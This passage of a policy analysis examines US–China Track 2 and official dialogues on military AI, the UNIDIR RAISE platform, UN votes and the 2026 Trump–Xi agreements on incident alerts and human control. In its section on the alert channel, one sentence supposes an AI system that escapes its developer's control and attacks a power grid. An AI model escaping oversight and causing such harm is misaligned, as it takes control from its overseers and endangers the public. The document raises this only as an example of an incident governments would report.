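American and Chinese experts also met in Thailand in May 2024, the month of the two governments' first official talks on AI. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* does not name the organisers, but the meeting seems to belong to a separate series that began discussing AI around 2018. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's AI centre, said the two sides had talked past each other on autonomous weapons until they wrote down their definitions.

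In one of the group's exercises, an AI weapon accidentally killed a pilot from the other country. Participants realised that neither government would believe the other's explanation unless the other side had already done extensive work on safety and transparency. They therefore drafted testing standards and considered how a country could investigate an accident credibly and keep the system out of use until it had fixed the fault. The American team met Pentagon officials before the trip and planned to do so again afterwards.

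Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank, and the Geneva Centre for Security Policy held four roundtables for the five nuclear powers between 2022 and 2024. Strategic Foresight Group's *Roundtable on AI-NC3 Interface* (2024) describes the meeting of 4–6 December 2024, which dealt with AI in nuclear command, control and communications. Political leaders, military officials and experts discussed human control, AI decisions that operators can explain, and humanitarian law. One suggestion was that a state using AI to detect an attack should have a second source of information to check the AI against. Participants considered transparency desirable but thought the necessary verification was impractical for now.

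SIPRI's closed meeting in Stockholm on 9–10 September 2026 resembled RAISE more closely in its mix of participants. Officials from defence and foreign ministries met companies, academics and staff from the Red Cross, NATO and UNIDIR. They discussed how to build humanitarian law into the design and purchase of military AI, and the project will produce recommendations for states. SIPRI (2026) does not list the countries represented, so the meeting is not evidence of US–China contact.

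| Dialogue | Who attends | Ties to government | Confidentiality | Subject | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE | Experts and companies from several regions | Two ministry officials on the public list | Closed roundtables, public conferences | Military AI in general | Policy brief |
| Brookings–Tsinghua | American and Chinese experts | Former officials, official observers, reports to governments | Closed, with public summaries since 2024 | AI and national security | Interim report, glossaries, joint proposals |
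| Thailand meeting | American and Chinese experts | Former officials, Pentagon briefings | Closed, organisers unnamed | Testing and accidents | None reported |
| Geneva roundtable | Political leaders, military officials and experts from five nuclear powers | Consultations with disarmament ambassadors | Summary without names | AI in nuclear command | List of principles |
| SIPRI dialogue | Ministries, companies, academics, international bodies | Defence and foreign ministry officials | Closed | Law in design and procurement | Recommendations planned |

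### Do unofficial talks achieve anything?

Hass told Edelman that he had often heard scepticism about Track 2, in government and since leaving it. Edelman, who has also worked in government, replied that governments keep "total deniability" about the ideas experts explore, and that officials lack the time for "100-hour dialogues" and long studies of every detail. The work on accident investigations supports this last point, since it needed technical knowledge and patience more than authority.

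Xiao and Zhu write that the Brookings and Tsinghua teams kept meeting twice a year even at the lowest point in US–China relations. However, Xiao said in 2025 that new sanctions made the dialogue harder.

The most obvious weakness of unofficial dialogues is that experts can't make commitments for their governments. Kyle Chan of Brookings, quoted in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), said official talks matter because they show a "green light from the top in China". Edelman largely concedes this, claiming only that Track 2 may have better ideas than diplomats, not better access. But governments can ignore good ideas. Jiang (2026) cites a 2021 report by Chinese and American think tanks on cyberattacks against nuclear command systems, whose points never made it into US–China policy. Even after years of unofficial meetings, the two sides brought different expectations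 to the Biden administration's one official AI dialogue with China, which Hass himself called "shambolic" for that reason.

Some sceptics suspect that such meetings become an end in themselves. Edelman answered that "no one wants to have a conversation for its own sake". Hass added that progress is uneven, and that sudden advances can follow meetings that seem to achieve nothing. He may be right, but one could defend a dialogue that never achieves anything in the same way. The glossaries and Kahl's proposals are a better defence, because outsiders can read them and judge their value.

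Influence is harder to judge. Kahl said the teams were proud that Biden and Xi had endorsed human control over nuclear weapons in November 2024, after the experts had agreed on it. A participant in the Thailand meeting told DefenseScoop that AI would probably not have been on the agenda of the leaders' 2023 summit without Track 2. Both claims are plausible, but they come from people with an interest in showing that the dialogues had influence, and neither is supported by a document showing that officials took the idea from the experts. Such proof is unlikely, because a government that wants to be able to disown a conversation has little reason to record which ideas it took from it.

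Closed talks also carry a security risk. *Topics for track IIs*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), warns that they could reveal sensitive AI capabilities. One American in the Thailand group assumed that someone at every meeting was collecting intelligence. He didn't mind, because an intelligence officer's report would get the group's message to Beijing faster.

### What RAISE gains and loses by being broad

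UNIDIR calls RAISE the only multistakeholder platform with experts from all five permanent members of the Security Council and all UN regional groups. The public list includes nobody at a French institution, so the claim must depend on someone's nationality or on unlisted members. Even so, RAISE includes people the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue leaves out, such as analysts from Russia, South Asia and Africa.

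RAISE includes participants from the Global South, which gives its conclusions a legitimacy that a deal between two powers would lack. In Geneva, Edelman heard from poorer countries that felt they were "receivers, not givers" of the rules on AI. Sun insists that US–China cooperation should not become a "G2" that governs for everyone else, and a UN setting makes this easier to believe. Participants from the Global South can also raise problems that neither Washington nor Beijing has much reason to put first, such as what happens when an imported system fails.

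RAISE's larger group leaves American and Chinese participants less time to speak and may make them less candid. If its 26 listed members shared six hours of discussion equally, the seven from American and Chinese institutions would have little more than an hour and a half between them. The bilateral teams in Munich had two days. An American expert may be less willing to tell Russian analysts and competing companies how a weapon fails, and a Chinese expert may feel the same about an audience that includes American suppliers. Kahl's proposals on air intercepts and nuclear command need to be discussed in the smaller bilateral meetings.

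RAISE is better placed to extend such work once the two powers have started it. Meserole hoped that norms would spread from the two countries to others, and the glossaries would be a practical place to begin. RAISE's members could add Russian, Indian or Kenyan definitions of an autonomous weapon to the American and Chinese ones without asking either power to revise its own.

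## Have governments moved closer, and did RAISE contribute?

The United States and China have moved somewhat closer on AI since May 2026, after two years without official talks. They have opened a dialogue, agreed to alert each other to serious AI incidents and, by the American account, agreed that humans must be involved in military decisions. But at the UN, the United States has gone from co-sponsoring a resolution on military AI to voting against one. RAISE may have helped make some of this possible, but officials give other reasons.

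### Talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first talks on AI, which Hass called "shambolic", in Geneva in May 2024. It is unclear how much they said about military AI. According to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, the talks led to Presidents Biden and Xi's agreement that November on human control over nuclear weapons, so nuclear command may have come up. The agreement's one specific commitment concerned the decision to use nuclear weapons and placed no limits on conventional weapons or on AI systems that could give a false warning to the person deciding.

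The two governments did not formally discuss AI risks again until 2026. When Donald Trump visited Beijing on 13–15 May, he and Xi agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. China's announcement gave no details of the dialogue's scope. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, which is a different subject from military use of AI. He expected the talks to start within four to eight weeks, but they started after about eighteen weeks.

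The first session took place in New York on 20 September, during trade consultations. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese delegation and Bessent led the American one, which included the US trade representative, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Xinhua gave the AI discussion a single sentence. China's commerce ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), added only that this was the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism. Neither account mentions military AI, and every participating official they name is responsible for trade or finance, so the two sides probably didn't discuss it in any detail.

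Trump and Xi agreed on an AI alert system at the White House later that month, although Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails that might make the United States lose its lead. ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes Bessent describing the system as a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. He also expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release.

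Whether the channel covers military accidents depends on what counts as "serious". An AI system that escapes its developer's control and attacks a power grid would presumably qualify. A naval drone that fires by mistake might qualify too, but the people who could explain it work in the armed forces. Before the September session, Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* had proposed dealing with this through a standing dialogue with shared definitions, notification procedures and reviews after each incident. Under the proposal, existing defence channels, such as the telephone link between the two militaries, would take on military AI.

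Soon afterwards, one of those military channels, the two armed forces' working group on crisis communication, held its fourth meeting in Washington on 2–3 November. According to the Chinese defence ministry's account, published by Global Times (2026), officers discussed how to avoid "misunderstanding and miscalculation" and how to carry out what the presidents had agreed. The account does not mention AI, though the officers may have discussed it under either heading.

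Military AI came up when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. He then described the agreement more narrowly, saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

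These versions differ in the cases that worry specialists in accidental war. If a person must be involved in every military decision, a drone can't open fire on its own. If the rule covers only the launch of major operations, a general could approve an offensive and leave the choice of targets to software. The narrower rule probably wouldn't cover a single drone that mistakes a patrol boat for a threat, because nobody launched a major operation. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

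The Shenzhen agreement still goes further than the 2024 nuclear statement because it also covers conventional forces. The presidents reached it in the same week that the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, and Bessent insisted that competition over AI would not affect the agreement. Rivals can evidently agree on a principle without first rebuilding trust, though applying it may be harder.

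### Summits and votes at the UN

US and Chinese support for multilateral texts on military AI has mostly weakened since 2023. In the table, "did not oppose" could mean that a country voted in favour, abstained or did not vote.

| Year | Text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | REAIM call to action, The Hague | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| 2024 | REAIM blueprint, Seoul | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
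| 2024 | UN resolution on military AI | Co-sponsored | Did not oppose |
| 2025 | UN resolution on military AI | Opposed | Did not oppose |
| 2025 | UN resolution on AI in nuclear command | Opposed | Did not oppose |
| 2026 | REAIM declaration, A Coruña | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

At A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the declaration. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reproduces China's official position. Li Chijiang, who led the Chinese delegation, said that weapons should always remain under human control and that the UN should have a role in governance. He also said China would continue to bring AI into its armed forces while avoiding an arms race.

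Jin Liang, a reporter for Beijing Daily, thought the United States refused because it wanted to protect its technological lead, and China refused because it found "responsible use" too vague and feared that the rules would favour countries already ahead. Jin is much harsher about American motives than Chinese ones, so his explanation warrants some caution. But he also argued that both governments doubt anyone could verify compliance, which is consistent with what American experts have said about inspecting drones.

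The General Assembly took up military AI only in 2024. Until then, states had discussed it in smaller groups outside the UN, according to UNODA's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*. The draft of the first resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2024), had 22 sponsors, including the United States, South Korea, the Netherlands and many other European states, as well as Brazil, Chile, Kenya, the Philippines and Singapore. Only Russia and North Korea voted against the resolution.

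A year later the United States joined them in voting against. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that the First Committee approved the 2025 resolution by 166 votes to 5, with Burundi and Israel also opposed. The resolution's main practical step was a three-day meeting for states to exchange views. The United States objected to where such a process might lead. Its *Explanation of vote* rejected "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI", but welcomed talks with other countries outside the UN.

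China takes nearly the opposite view on the choice of forum. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said in September 2026 that China wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI and was willing to continue its dialogue with Washington, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). The disagreement is awkward for RAISE because UNIDIR belongs to the UN system. But RAISE has no authority that Washington could object to, and UNIDIR has received American funding.

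The meeting took place in Geneva on 15–17 June 2026, and the United States did not attend. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes presentations on systems already in use, including Maven, which had helped American forces identify targets in Iran earlier that year. Participants considered responses ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to voluntary exchanges of information. Russia rejected any binding measure, and the meeting ended without a consensus on measures, though most participants wanted to keep talking.

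The next resolution gave them a way to do so. On 30 October 2026, 171 states voted in the First Committee for a text that provides for a "structured dialogue" on responsible military use of AI (Nguyen, 2026, *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*). That is five more than in 2025, though the total doesn't show how Washington and Beijing voted. After the June meeting, Vestner and Cleobury (2026, *AI in the Military Domain*) had suggested that such exchanges could grow into a single permanent forum, though they expected the great powers' reluctance to make that difficult.

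### How much do states agree on?

UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, said in a lecture at Tsinghua University in mid-2026 that a global convention on military AI was unrealistic in the current political climate, according to Yang in *‘Machine warfare is coming’*. He thought countries still broadly agreed that humanitarian law applies to AI weapons, that humans must control the use of force, and that AI should stay out of nuclear command.

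Geiss's point about humanitarian law has the best support. In its 2024 resolution, the UN General Assembly affirmed that international law, including humanitarian and human rights law, applies throughout the life cycle of military AI. India (2025) voted for the following year's resolution and agreed that humanitarian law governs armed conflict, but abstained on two paragraphs because it does not accept human rights obligations in such conflict. The American delegation objected in 2025 to UN control, not to humanitarian law.

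States also agree on human control over force, at least in wording, but they disagree about making it law. China endorsed human control at A Coruña, and Bessent's account of Shenzhen includes a version of it. At a UN conference on autonomous weapons in November 2026, 128 states agreed to spend two years drafting an international instrument, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). Nearly 100 countries had wanted to negotiate a binding ban. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weaker result to opposition from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia, and the states left open whether any future measures would be binding.

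The votes do not support Geiss's claim about nuclear command. In December 2025 the General Assembly adopted a resolution demanding human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, "including those that integrate artificial intelligence technology", by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations. The nuclear-armed states that voted against it included the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. The resolution allowed AI inside the command system as long as people stayed in control, so Geiss's principle is stricter than the text these states rejected.

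The United States had agreed with China on human control a year before the vote, and had made a similar pledge with Britain and France in 2022. A vote against the resolution therefore does not imply support for letting machines launch nuclear weapons. The main nuclear powers share the narrower principle that a person must decide whether to use the weapons. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua, quoted by AI Safety in China, considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command unrealistic. He would prefer to extend the US–China agreement to the other nuclear powers and add detailed rules for assessing risk.

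Countries did not divide neatly by region either. Britain and France co-sponsored the 2024 resolution on military AI but opposed the one on nuclear command. Mexico helped lead the nuclear resolution, while Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic voted against it. Japan, which depends on American nuclear protection, abstained. It cited the need to balance AI's opportunities and risks, according to Transcend's *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems*.

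Geiss was right about the convention, given Russia's refusal to accept binding measures and America's absence in June. At Tsinghua he suggested a moratorium instead, under which states would agree not to cross technical thresholds defined by scientists. He said he wished the United States and China would address it. Zhou Bo, a retired Chinese senior colonel at the event, also wanted the two powers to lead on rules without waiting for Europe. A moratorium would still need a way to check that neither side had secretly crossed a threshold.

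### Did RAISE influence any of this?

Evidence of RAISE's influence could include official texts that borrow its wording, officials who credit it, or governments that adopt its proposals. The evidence would need to be specific to RAISE, because many organisations were discussing the same ideas. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, by Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, describes AI appearing on the agendas of forums inside and outside the UN in 2025.

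The General Assembly's resolution on military AI uses the phrase "life cycle", but this is weak evidence of RAISE's influence. Engineers and procurement officials have long used the phrase, and the United States had already put it in a 2023 declaration on military AI that dozens of countries endorsed. The timing does fit, since RAISE's policy brief of September 2024 made life cycle management one of its six priorities, and UNIDIR and Microsoft presented these at the REAIM summit before the resolution's sponsors circulated their draft on 16 October. A reference to a "living lexicon" would be much better evidence, since that was RAISE's own proposal.

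Officials have given other explanations for their actions. According to a UN transcript, the Dutch delegate presenting the 2025 resolution said that feedback from bilateral talks, small groups and open consultations had helped shape the text. RAISE could have contributed to some of those conversations, but the delegate was describing the sponsors' own consultations. RAISE does not appear in the American explanation of its 2025 vote or in the Chinese position reproduced by Geopolitechs, though those are only two documents. States' submissions to the UN would be a better place to look, and the Secretary-General's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025) collects many of them.

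Among the governments' decisions, the US–China alert system looks most like a proposal from unofficial experts. Xiao Qian, a RAISE member, called on 12 May 2026 for ways to communicate about AI incidents. This was the day before Trump's visit began and four months before the presidents agreed on the system. But she also belongs to the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, whose members had worked out such ideas in more detail, and RAISE's brief has no procedure for reporting accidents. If unofficial talks influenced the alert system, the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue is a more likely source than RAISE.

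Fear of what other people might do with powerful AI also gave both governments a more immediate reason to act. Bessent said in May that the dialogue should keep advanced models from non-state actors, and in November he warned of "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Chinese experts expressed similar concerns around the time of the Beijing summit. Xiao cited cyber and biological threats, and the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a prominent think tank, pointed to Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, as an example of rapidly advancing capabilities.

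This explains the new dialogue and the alert system better than RAISE does, although the evidence that biological threats moved the leaders themselves is weaker than the evidence that cyberattacks did. It explains the Shenzhen agreement on military decisions less well. For that agreement, the presidents could build on the 2024 nuclear statement and on policies both countries already professed. They gave up little by agreeing that a human should be involved, particularly if the rule applies only to major operations.

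Geiss's own explanation is similar. At a UN press conference in October, he said that concerns about AI's impact were "already transcending geopolitical blocs" and prompting major powers to act, according to ABC News. He gave the proposed US–China alert system as an example but didn't attribute it to UNIDIR.

UNIDIR could fairly reply that diplomats seldom name the meeting where they first heard an idea. Diplomats may also use UNIDIR's research to prepare a speech, or return from a conference with a better question for their own defence ministry, without leaving a public trace. RAISE also has direct links to three sponsors of the 2024 resolution, through its Dutch and Kenyan ministry members and its South Korean funding.

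RAISE could plausibly have had some influence on the UN resolutions through these links. But the Netherlands and South Korea were already working together on military AI through REAIM before RAISE existed, and would probably have proposed a resolution without it. RAISE may have helped them refine the text or win support from other countries. RAISE has no comparable links to the officials who negotiated the US–China agreements, so it could only have influenced those agreements through experts such as Xiao.
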